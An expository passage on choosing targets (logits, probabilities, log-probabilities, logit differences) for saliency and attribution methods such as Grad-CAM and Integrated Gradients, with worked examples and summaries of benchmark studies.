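A quantity that has no effect on predictions can still carry information about the input. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits. They then added the same constant to all the logits and looked at how the reconstruction changed. Their classifiers included one with standard training and one trained to be robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

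For the robust network, shifts between −0.30 and 0.30 mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. They also changed shapes slightly, and in one picture three hockey players merged into one. For the standard network, Teterwak and colleagues report a much weaker effect, with some changes in colour and a loss of content at large negative shifts. The two results are not directly comparable, because they shifted the standard network by only −0.1 to 0.1, as larger shifts destroyed the content.

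Teterwak and colleagues also tested the relationship in the other direction, by changing the brightness of photographs and finding the constant shift that best explained the change in the logits. The fitted shift rose steadily with brightness for the robust network, but rose and then fell for the standard one. They note that the softmax removes the shift, so training does not require the classifier to relate it to the image. They attribute the relationship to an inductive bias of training, a tendency that the loss does not require.

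The common component in these networks therefore contains more than noise. A logit map can include pixels that affect the logit through the image's contrast or brightness, even if those pixels do not favour one class over another.

### Subtracting the mean logit

One reply to Srinivas and Fleuret is that users of saliency maps have one trained network, not a family of equivalent ones. Once the network's weights are fixed, the cat logit has a definite value and gradient, and the gradient correctly describes what would raise that logit. Shift invariance is consistent with this, but it shows that raising the logit is different from making the network more confident that the picture shows a cat.

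Lerma and Lucas say a classifier's logits can be viewed either as its intended output, with probabilities as a convenient way to display them, or as an intermediate step in computing the probabilities. They prefer the second view because training compares probabilities with labels. Even loss functions that take logits apply a softmax internally. This is a good reason to use probabilities when explaining a prediction, but a user may still want to study an intermediate quantity such as a logit.

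A user who wants to keep the logit can remove the shared shift by subtracting the mean of all n logits:

z̃_c = z_c − (1/n) Σ_j z_j.

Adding g to every logit also raises their mean by g, so the *centred logit* z̃_c does not change. In the example, the mean of the three logit gradients is (3, 0, 0.67), and subtracting it from the cat logit's gradient gives (0, 1, 1.33). Both versions of the network give this result. Input u now scores zero, as it does for the probability.

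Centring makes the logit's gradient independent of g, but the gradient still doesn't explain the cat's probability. It now ranks w above v, whereas v's score for the probability was about ten times w's. The centred logit averages the logit differences between the cat and every class with equal weights. The log-probability weights the same differences by the classes' probabilities, so the car, at 0.6%, counts for very little. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all the weight in the mean goes to tokens the model was unlikely to produce.

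Centring may also have little effect on some networks. Let h be the last hidden activation and w_j the row of output weights for class j. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_j is (p_j − y_j)h, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row at its initial value. That value is usually close to zero because it is an average of many random numbers, and weight decay shrinks it further. The mean logit should then vary little with the input. This argument does not hold in general for optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately. One can check a given network by averaging its rows of output weights.

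Several theoretical papers routinely remove the shared shift. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) calls the mean logit "dynamically irrelevant" and describes training entirely in centred logits. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses a projection that removes the shift from a language model's logits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked numerically that a shift can depend on the hidden state without affecting the output. It rewrote a small softmax layer in 100 ways, also changing the coordinates of the hidden state, and no probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains on a mixture of two models' logits, explains that shared shifts can appear in trained models because they do not change the loss.

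Some training objectives do constrain the shift. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) analyses the z-loss, a penalty of the form λ(log Z − k)² with k constant. Adding the same amount a to every logit raises log Z by a, which changes the penalty but not the cross-entropy. The logit and the log-probability would have the same gradient at an input if log Z were constant around it. The penalty does not guarantee this, because it acts on the value of log Z at the training inputs and not on its slope.

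The paper also shows how to build centring into a network by subtracting the average row of the output weights from each row. Every prediction stays the same, and the logits are already centred.

Centring is relevant to attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at its next token. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a graph runs from the prompt's tokens through internal features to nodes for the output logits, and its edges measure the linear effects of one node on another. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the PyPI page for a library that makes these graphs, lists default limits of ten logit nodes and a cumulative probability of 0.95.

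To simplify a graph, Ameisen and colleagues weight each logit node by its token's probability and keep the nodes with the most influence on the weighted outputs. This weighting alone would not remove the common component. A feature that raised every token's logit equally would still have strong edges to all the output nodes, unless one centred the logits first.

Ameisen and colleagues also switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this divergence better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. Since a shift shared by all logits does not affect the KL divergence, this is evidence that the graphs do not consist mainly of effects that cancel in the softmax.

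### Integrated Gradients and implementation invariance

Lerma and Lucas claim that Integrated Gradients must use probabilities because it would no longer be "model-agnostic" with logits. They appear to mean the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*, which requires an attribution method to give identical scores for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs.

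In the cat, dog and car classifier, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives attributions of (3, 1, 2) for the cat's logit in the original network and (0, 0, 5) in the altered one. For the cat's probability, it gives about (0, 0.35, 0.19) in both networks.

If the model's outputs are probabilities, the two networks are equivalent and should have the same scores, so Lerma and Lucas are right that the logit scores violate implementation invariance. If the outputs are logits, the networks are not equivalent, and the axiom does not require their scores to match. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom in both cases if the user applies it to the function that defines equivalence.

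Sundararajan and colleagues define a network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which supports the first reading. But they state completeness for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and their method does not require a probability. Their reason for wanting implementation invariance gives Lerma and Lucas more support. A network may have more freedom in its parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training could produce different parameters for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for this reason. If the function of interest is the prediction, a shared shift in the logits is this kind of freedom.

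The log-probability, the logit difference and the centred logit can also be targets. Each is a function of the predicted probabilities, so Integrated Gradients gives two networks the same scores if they always predict the same probabilities.

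## Where probability and log-probability give different attributions

At any one input, the gradient of the probability is p_c times the gradient of the log-probability, so the two attribution maps differ only in scale. But because p_c varies between inputs, a method that adds up gradients from several inputs weights those inputs differently for the two targets. The totals can then have different proportions or even rank features differently. The two targets can also disagree when comparing the sizes of scores between inputs, or when changing a feature by a large amount instead of taking a derivative.

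### Saturation

Compared with the log-odds gradient, the log-probability gradient is smaller by the factor 1 − p_c and the probability gradient by the factor p_c(1 − p_c):

| p_c | Factor for the log-probability | Factor for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The probability is *saturated* when it is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient almost vanishes. The log-probability gradient almost vanishes only when the probability is near 1. Near 0 it keeps almost its full size, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 adds little to the probability but raises its logarithm as much as any other doubling.

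Suppose two photographs have the same log-odds gradient, but the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The log-probability gradient is then twice as large for the second photograph, while the probability gradient is 250 times as large for the first. Whether the ears matter more in one photograph than in the other therefore depends on the target, even though the two targets produce identical-looking maps for each photograph.

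Grad-CAM takes its gradients at the photograph itself, where a good classifier is often nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas give vanishing gradients as the drawback of using probabilities with this method. Rescaling corrects for this in a single heatmap, unless rounding interferes. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, so the computed value of 1 − p_c, the relative weight on the target class's own logit gradient, is zero. The weights on the other classes, −p_j, survive because the same arithmetic can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸. The heatmap then contains only the other classes' maps with their signs reversed, and rescaling cannot restore the target class's contribution.

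This may be why the axolotl disappeared from Cai's probability map. The log-probability has the same problem, because its weight on the target class is also 1 − p_c. The log-odds avoid it if the software computes them as z_c − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(z_j), whose derivative with respect to z_c is always 1.

Path methods, which combine gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the photograph, are less affected by saturation. The series usually includes inputs with intermediate probabilities, where the probability gradient is large. For Integrated Gradients, completeness also guarantees that the scores do not all vanish. If the probability is 0.001 at the baseline and almost 1 at the photograph, the scores must add up to about 0.999, however flat the function is near the photograph.

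### Integrated Gradients in the three-class example

In the cat, dog and car classifier, the straight path from the zero baseline to u = v = w = 1 is u = v = w = α, with α running from 0 to 1. Along this path, the cat, dog and car logits are 6α, 4α and α. The gradient of the cat's log-probability is zero with respect to u, 2p_dog + p_car with respect to v, and 4p_car with respect to w.

| α | p_cat | p_dog | p_car | Gradient for v | Gradient for w |
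|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Integrated Gradients averages the last two columns over the path. For the probability, it first multiplies each gradient by p_cat at that point on the path. Each feature differs from its baseline by 1, so these averages are the scores.

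| Target | u | v | w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat log-probability | 0 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Cat probability | 0 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

By completeness, the sums are the changes in each target, such as the probability's rise from 0.333 to 0.876.

Input w matters much more here than in the endpoint gradient, where v's score was about ten times w's. Because w raises the probability of "cat" by suppressing "car", it has little effect by the end of the path, where "car" is already improbable. At the baseline, "car" is as probable as "dog", and w has a larger gradient than v until α reaches about 0.14. Over half of w's log-probability score comes from the first fifth of the path, compared with less than a third of v's. The endpoint gradient measures the effect of a small further change, whereas the path average also includes each input's earlier effect in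 ruling out "car".

The two targets divide the credit differently because the probability gives more weight to later points on the path. Its extra factor, p_cat, is 2.6 times as large at the end as at the beginning, and v dominates at the end. The ratio of v's score to w's is therefore 1.83 for the probability and 1.55 for the log-probability. Both targets give the same order in this example, but they can give different ones, as Nguyen's test on a language model showed.

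On a longer path, attributions for the logit difference, log-probability and probability can highlight almost separate sets of inputs if the network relies on different features at different stages. Suppose a two-class network's logit difference rises steadily from −20 at the baseline to 20 at the photograph. Integrated Gradients for the logit difference then gives every part of the path equal weight. For the log-probability, about 97% of the total comes from the first half of the path, where p_c is below 0.5. For the probability, 80% comes from the middle ninth, where p_c rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 evenly spaced steps, three steps supply about 92% of the probability total.

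The choice of baseline also matters more with the log-probability. Suppose p_c is 0.9 at the input. The probability scores add up to about 0.9 whether p_c is 0.001 or 0.000001 at the baseline, but the log-probability scores add up to 6.8 with the first baseline and 13.7 with the second. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero. No neutral baseline can meet this recommendation for the log-probability, which is near zero only when the network is almost certain of the class.

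The log-probability scores have the advantage of a meaning in information theory. In the example, the three inputs together reduce the surprise of learning that the answer is "cat" by 0.97 natural units, or 1.39 bits. Lerma and Lucas say they tried the log-probability because of this connection with information gain.

### Where the output levels off along the path

Averaging gradients along a path only partly solves the problem of flat functions, because the function may be flat along a long stretch of the path. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much such stretches contribute to the attribution when the target is a logit. In one of their examples, the logit for the class "harvester" made nearly all of its increase in the first third of the path from a grey image to the photograph, then stayed almost constant.

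Miglani and colleagues split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, and computed Integrated Gradients separately for the two parts. By completeness, the scores from the second part add up to a tenth of the total. Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. They averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using a zero baseline.

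| Network | Share of the path before the split | Size of second-part scores relative to first-part scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 |

The size in the last column is the Euclidean length of the list of scores. In all three networks, the flat stretch contributed more to the map than the part in which the logit rose. The scores from the flat stretch were also less informative. Miglani and colleagues blanked out pixels from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, then measured the area between the two resulting output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the first part of the path, 0.157 with the second and 0.249 with the whole path.

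Using the probability can suppress this contribution. If the network is almost certain throughout the flat stretch, the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is close to zero there. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, and the flat stretch keeps its influence. Miglani and colleagues derive the factor by ignoring the gradients of the other logits, but their conclusion also holds for the exact formula, where the same factor multiplies the log-odds gradient. They also warn that the softmax can amplify gradients when the probability levels off at a lower value. Since the factor never exceeds 0.25, this amplification can only be relative to the rest of the path.

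If the class probability stays near zero for a while at the start of a path, that stretch contributes almost nothing to the probability's attributions but has almost full weight in the log-probability's.

Other researchers change the path or the weighting instead of the target. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the logit to find the part of the path where the network makes its decision, and shows an image for which the gradient 2% of the way along the path gives a good explanation alone. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that leaves the flat region sooner, and illustrates this with curves of the softmax probability. The two papers use different outputs to locate the flat region, and these outputs may not agree on where it is. In the cat, dog and car example, the cat's logit rises at a constant rate along the path, while the slope of its log-probability falls from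 2.33 to 0.27.

### Averages over several inputs

The same difference in weighting affects any average over separate inputs, such as a summary of the features a classifier relies on across a dataset. For example, a classifier might have two classes, cat and dog, and two features, s and t. The first photograph has a cat probability of 0.8 and a log-odds gradient of (3, 1), and the second has a cat probability of 0.1 and a log-odds gradient of (1, 3).

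| | p_cat | Log-odds gradient (s, t) | Log-probability gradient (s, t) | Probability gradient (s, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.8 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.48, 0.16) |
| Second photograph | 0.1 | (1, 3) | (0.9, 2.7) | (0.09, 0.27) |
| Average | | (2, 2) | (0.75, 1.45) | (0.285, 0.215) |

For each photograph, one feature's attribution is three times the other's under all three targets. When the attributions are averaged over the two photographs, t scores higher under the log-probability, s scores higher under the probability, and the two are equal under the log-odds. The log-probability gives the second photograph 4.5 times the weight of the first, because the network assigns "cat" a low probability there. The probability gives the first photograph 1.8 times the weight of the second, because the first photograph's probability of 0.8 is closer to 0.5.

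Rescaling each photograph's map before averaging would remove the disagreement, since both photographs would then count equally whichever target is used. It would also discard any real difference in how sensitive the network is to each photograph.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of one image, can produce the same disagreement if the noise changes the predicted probability. The disagreement can also arise when a language model's answer has several tokens. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and its gradient is proportional to the gradient of the answer's probability, by the rule for a single input. Adding up the tokens' separate probabilities instead gives a different map, in which low-probability tokens contribute little.

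### Finite changes

Many explanations remove or replace a feature and record what happens to the output. If two such changes start from the same input, the one that leaves the higher probability also leaves the higher log-probability, so the signed order of the changes is the same for both targets. Their proportions are not. Setting each input of the three-class example to zero in turn gives these changes:

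| Input set to zero | Cat logit | Cat log-probability | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| v | −1 | −0.57 | −0.38 |
| w | −2 | −0.27 | −0.21 |

Removing v changes the log-probability 2.1 times as much as removing w does, and the probability 1.8 times as much. As with Integrated Gradients, w matters more than we would expect from its endpoint gradient, since removing it raises the car's probability from 0.6% to 24%.

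When some changes raise the probability and others lower it, ranking them by absolute value can give opposite orders for probability and log-probability, because the logarithm magnifies falls relative to rises. Suppose the probability starts at 0.5, one removal raises it to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.2. The first removal has the larger effect on the probability (0.4 against −0.3), but the second has the larger effect on the log-probability (−0.92 against 0.59).

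### Advice and tests by method

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They suggest that Grad-CAM and some of its derivatives may work better with logits, while path methods such as Integrated Gradients may give more robust results with probabilities. They add that log-probability may deserve attention as a third option.

Their evidence for the third option is the small trial in which Grad-CAM's probability and log-probability maps barely differed. A variant that keeps only positive gradients behaved the same way, since multiplying gradients by a positive number does not change their signs. Only RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a sequence of inputs, gave visibly different maps, and the trial did not measure which were more accurate.

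Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They retrained image classifiers to predict a chosen class when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The networks predicted that class for at least 99.8% of images with the trigger, so an accurate attribution map for the class should highlight the trigger. They tested on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

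To score a map, Yang and colleagues replaced its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. The *attack success rate* is the share of images that the network still assigns to the attacker's class, so a lower rate indicates a better map. *Trigger recall* is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map highlights. Yang and colleagues computed both measures for nine attribution methods, once with logits as the target and once with probabilities.

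Methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to do better with probabilities, while path methods tended to do better with logits. Results for plain gradients and related methods fluctuated, although logits gave them better trigger recall. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes, but the datasets also differ in image size, and the ImageNet network was larger.

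| Type of method | Target favoured by Lerma and Lucas | Target favoured by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and similar | Logit | Probability |
| Path methods | Probability | Logit |

The two sets of advice are opposites, and for Grad-CAM the benchmark's is more convincing. Vanishing gradients do not change the ranking of pixels within a single image unless rounding interferes, and using the probability helps by subtracting the maps of competing classes, as in Cai's picture of a cat and a boxer.

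The evidence for path methods is mixed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports better results with probabilities on a different benchmark. In the main text of their paper, Yang and colleagues assign logits to the path methods for their later ranking of all nine methods, but in the appendix they state that they used probabilities.

The measure used to score the maps can also favour one of the targets. In the three-class example, a logit map ranks u first. Removing u lowers the cat's logit by 3 but doesn't change its probability. The logit map therefore does best if the score is the fall in the cat's logit after removing the top-ranked input, and worst if the score is the fall in the cat's probability.

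This bias probably does not explain the benchmark's main results. Attack success depends only on which class the network ranks first, and trigger recall does not use the network's outputs at all. Yang and colleagues also used a third measure, based on logits, which gives a map a higher score when replacing its pixels lowers the logit of the attacker's class and restores that of the true class. A component common to both logits would move them in the same direction, raising one part of the score and lowering the other. When they replaced the logits with probabilities, the best-scoring target for each method stayed the same.

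Cai's evaluation leans the opposite way, since its main measures use changes in the softmax probability. One of them, Average Drop, measures what share of the probability is lost when the network is given only the highlighted parts of the image. Cai acknowledges that such measures can mislead. A "Fake-CAM" that highlights almost every pixel equally explains nothing, yet it gets nearly perfect scores on three of the evaluation's six measures, including Average Drop.

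## Attributions for one class rather than another

Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "cat" often has another label in mind, such as "dog". In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", Q is called the *foil*, and the usual target is the logit difference z_P − z_Q. A map for P alone may not answer the question, because one part of an image can raise several logits. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives the example of a photograph containing a zebra and an African elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, gave the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra for "zebra", though the paper warns that such maps are not meaningful for every class.

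### What cancels and what remains

In the cat, dog and car classifier, we can work out each contrast from the gradients of the separate logits:

| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | Car logit | Cat minus dog | Cat minus car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out, so w scores zero for cat minus dog. Zero is correct for this comparison, but w still affects the prediction because it keeps the probability of car low. Using a map for "cat rather than dog" means assuming that the answer is one of the two.

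Evidence against the foil adds to the score just as evidence for the target class does. The input v scores 2 because it raises the cat's logit by 1 and lowers the dog's by 1. An input that only raised the cat's logit by 2, or only lowered the dog's by 2, would get the same score. A bright region on a cat-minus-dog map may therefore have no effect on the cat's logit.

Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of every gradient value. If a method then takes absolute values, it gives the same map for "why cat rather than dog?" and "why dog rather than cat?"

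Logits and log-probabilities give the same attributions here, because log p_P − log p_Q equals z_P − z_Q. A difference of probabilities can give different ones. For p_cat − p_dog, input v scores 0.421 and w scores 0.018. Input w no longer scores exactly zero because it lowers the car's probability, and most of that probability goes to the cat.

### Separating support for the target from evidence against the foil

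Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, recover the information that the subtraction loses by scoring concepts instead of pixels. Each concept is a direction in the activations of the network's penultimate layer, and they find ten per class by factorising the activations for image crops of that class into non-negative parts. A person can see what a concept stands for by looking at the crops that activate it most strongly. To score the concepts, they apply Integrated Gradients to the logit difference, with a baseline at which every concept is absent.

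They write each concept's score as P_i + Q_i. P_i is the concept's contribution to the target class's logit, and Q_i is its contribution to the foil's logit with the sign reversed. This gives three kinds of effect:

- *Shared*: the concept raises both logits, so P_i and Q_i partly or wholly cancel.
- *One-sided*: the concept affects mainly one of the two logits.
- *Contrastive*: the concept raises one logit and lowers the other.

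Whether an effect is shared, contrastive, or one-sided depends on the foil. In the three-class example, w is shared for cat and dog but contrastive for cat and car, while v is contrastive for cat and dog but one-sided for cat and car.

Visser and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their main example is the beagle, which the network often confuses with the English foxhound. One of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative score for this pair, meaning it favoured "foxhound", although an ordinary importance score would count it as evidence for "beagle". Another concept was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for distinguishing the two breeds. Several of the important concepts raised both logits. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured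 "beagle". This may help explain why the foxhound is the harder case, although two pairs are not enough to establish it.

They also removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measured the change in the logit difference. Removing concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking shifted the difference in the expected direction more than removing concepts chosen by a random ranking. The contrastive ranking's advantage over ranking by importance for the target class was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. This is unsurprising, because the contrastive scores attribute the same logit difference that the test measures, and the target-class ranking was not designed to find evidence for another class.

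Another experiment compared how removing the top concepts affected a pair of classes with how it affected broader groups, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, the removal also changed the dog group's score considerably. Across foils for 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues found that the effect tended to be more specific to the pair when the foil was less similar to the target class.

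Visser and colleagues warn that the factorisation loses some information, so the ranks and signs of the scores are more reliable than their sizes. They also draw the concepts only from images of the target class. If foxhounds have a distinctive feature that rarely appears in beagle photographs, the ten concepts may all miss it, and the explanation would omit part of the evidence for the foil.

### The probability as a contrast with every other class

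A probability target contrasts the class with all the others, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-class example, the dog has 95% of the probability not assigned to the cat, so the log-odds gradient, (0, 1.953, 0.190), is close to the cat-minus-dog gradient, (0, 2, 0). If the remaining probability were spread over many classes, contrasting the cat with any single one of them would not give a similar map.

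Cai showed that for Grad-CAM, too, a class's probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between its logit map and those of the other classes. Suppose that in his photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" is 5 on the cat and 2 on the dog, and the logit map for "boxer" is 1 on the cat and 6 on the dog. If these are the only two plausible classes, the probability map for "tiger cat" is proportional to the difference, which is 4 on the cat and −4 on the dog. Grad-CAM then sets the negative value to zero, which removes the dog from the map. If we set negative values to zero before subtracting, as some variants of Grad-CAM do with the gradients, the probability map is no longer a weighted sum of these differences.

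Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on classifiers of bird species, where the top two classes often look alike. Eriksson and colleagues repeated this experiment in their review, using a VGG-16 network and only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they computed a map, kept either its positive or its negative regions, and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's share of the two classes' combined probability. These are the averages for Grad-CAM:

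| Class | Regions kept | Original image | Logit map | Probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second | Positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Most likely | Negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second | Negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The probability maps separated the two classes much better than the logit maps. Keeping only the regions that supported the second class usually made it the more likely of the two. With the logit map, keeping even the regions marked as evidence against the second class raised its share from 0.288 to 0.402, although blurring most of an image may itself bring the two classes closer together.

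Eriksson and colleagues confirm the pattern in these numbers but object to the scoring. The original results are all scored by class probabilities, so they consider it obvious that a map computed from the probability will do better than one computed from the logit. The objection is even stronger for this table, because the share p_1/(p_1 + p_2) depends only on z_1 − z_2, so evidence common to both birds cannot affect it. The experiment shows that probability maps are better at finding what separates two likely classes, but not that logit maps are wrong about what raises a logit.

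Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but the negative areas were larger in every Grad-CAM example in the review. Eriksson and colleagues suspect a difference in plotting, which the original paper did not describe. They did find that the ordinary maps for the top two classes looked alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary.

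How much ordinary and contrastive maps differ depends on how close the top two classes are in probability. When the second class had a probability near zero, Eriksson and colleagues saw no visible difference. For images where that probability was below 0.1, the most likely class kept a share of 0.981 with the logit map's positive regions and 0.979 with the probability map's. These scores are weak evidence for comparing the maps, because the share started at 0.985 and had almost no room to improve. The shares for the negative regions still differed, at 0.442 for the logit map and 0.351 for the probability map.

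When there are many unlikely rival classes, the probability map subtracts an average of many different logit maps, which may largely cancel each other out. A large component common to every class's map would survive this averaging, so the similarity of the probability and logit maps suggests that this network's common component is small. Another result in the review also suggests this, because subtracting an equally weighted mean over the other classes left the maps almost unchanged.

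### Contrasts between words

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so there are many possible foils. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map usually gives the highest score to "from", which helps determine that the next word is a verb ending in "-ing". The word "dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", because dogs bark more often than they cry, and "stop" becomes important when the foil is "walking", because it suggests an unwelcome activity.

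Let q_t and q_f be the model's outputs for the target token and the foil, and let x_i be the embedding of the i-th prompt token. The contrastive gradient is

g*_i = ∇_{x_i}(q_t − q_f).

Yin and Neubig turn this vector into a score in two ways. The *contrastive gradient norm* adds up the absolute values of its components. *Contrastive gradient times input* is the dot product g*_i · x_i, which keeps the sign. They also define contrastive erasure, which blanks out a token and measures the change in q_t − q_f.

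To test the maps, they used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs slightly and is not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the foil for "themselves" is "herself", and the evidence is "teenagers". Simple rules picked out the evidence in each sentence. Yin and Neubig then ranked the tokens by score and took the reciprocal of the rank of the first evidence token, so that 1 means first place and 0.5 means second. They report this for 11 sets of sentences and two models, and averaging over the sets gives:

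| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores averaged 0.57 for both models. The contrastive maps were better on average than the non-contrastive ones in every case, but most gradient maps of either kind were only slightly better than random scores. For GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input was no better than random.

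Scores also varied widely between the sets being averaged. In sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store", the determiner is the evidence for a singular noun. When the determiner came directly before the noun, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.98 for GPT-2 and the contrastive version scored 0.60. When an adjective separated them, the ordinary version fell to 0.35 and the contrastive version scored 0.48. An ordinary map that nearly always favours the preceding token will score well whenever that token is the evidence. Yin and Neubig found that the advantage of the contrastive maps generally grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

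They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6% using the contrastive one. The gain from contrast was about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, on the border of statistical significance. The students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

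Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, kept the logit difference as the target but did not use gradients. These language models are transformers, in which each layer adds vectors to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. They calculate how much each added vector contributes to the logit difference, then trace the contributions back to the prompt tokens. For example, if two intermediate vectors contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and a token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the token's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

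On BLiMP and two other datasets, their scores matched the grammatical evidence more often than contrastive gradients or erasure did. In one sentence, where the verb "has" had to agree with the subject "report", their method ranked "report" highly. The three contrastive methods from the earlier study did not, and they gave different results from one another. All four methods used the same target, so choosing a good contrast does not by itself determine the attribution map.

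Both studies assume that the model uses the evidence that a grammar rule identifies. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of Yin and Neubig's sets for this reason. In "Many people have", either "many" or "people" could lead the model to use a plural verb, so a map that highlights "many" may correctly describe the model and still get a low score.

### Choosing a foil

Different foils give different attributions, all of them correct, because they are gradients of different quantities. In the three-class example, the cat-minus-car gradient is (0, 1, 4) and the cat-minus-dog gradient is (0, 2, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, −1, 4), the gradient for dog rather than car. The same subtraction works with any number of classes, so the contrasts between one class and each of the others determine all the remaining contrasts.

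Many of these contrasts may produce similar maps. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed a map for each of the 999 possible foils to a network's prediction of "bull mastiff". Most foils, such as "golf ball" or "minibus", highlighted the dog's face, but "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout. In another example, the foil "flamingo" shifted the highlighted region of a spoonbill from its body to its neck. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so the study doesn't show how often a similar foil produces a useful map.

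Their target is the cross-entropy loss with the foil as the label, not the logit difference. When the network is confident, the two have similar gradients. For the cat photograph in the three-class example, the loss for the label "dog" gives (0, 1.757, −0.024), compared with (0, 2, 0) for the logit difference.

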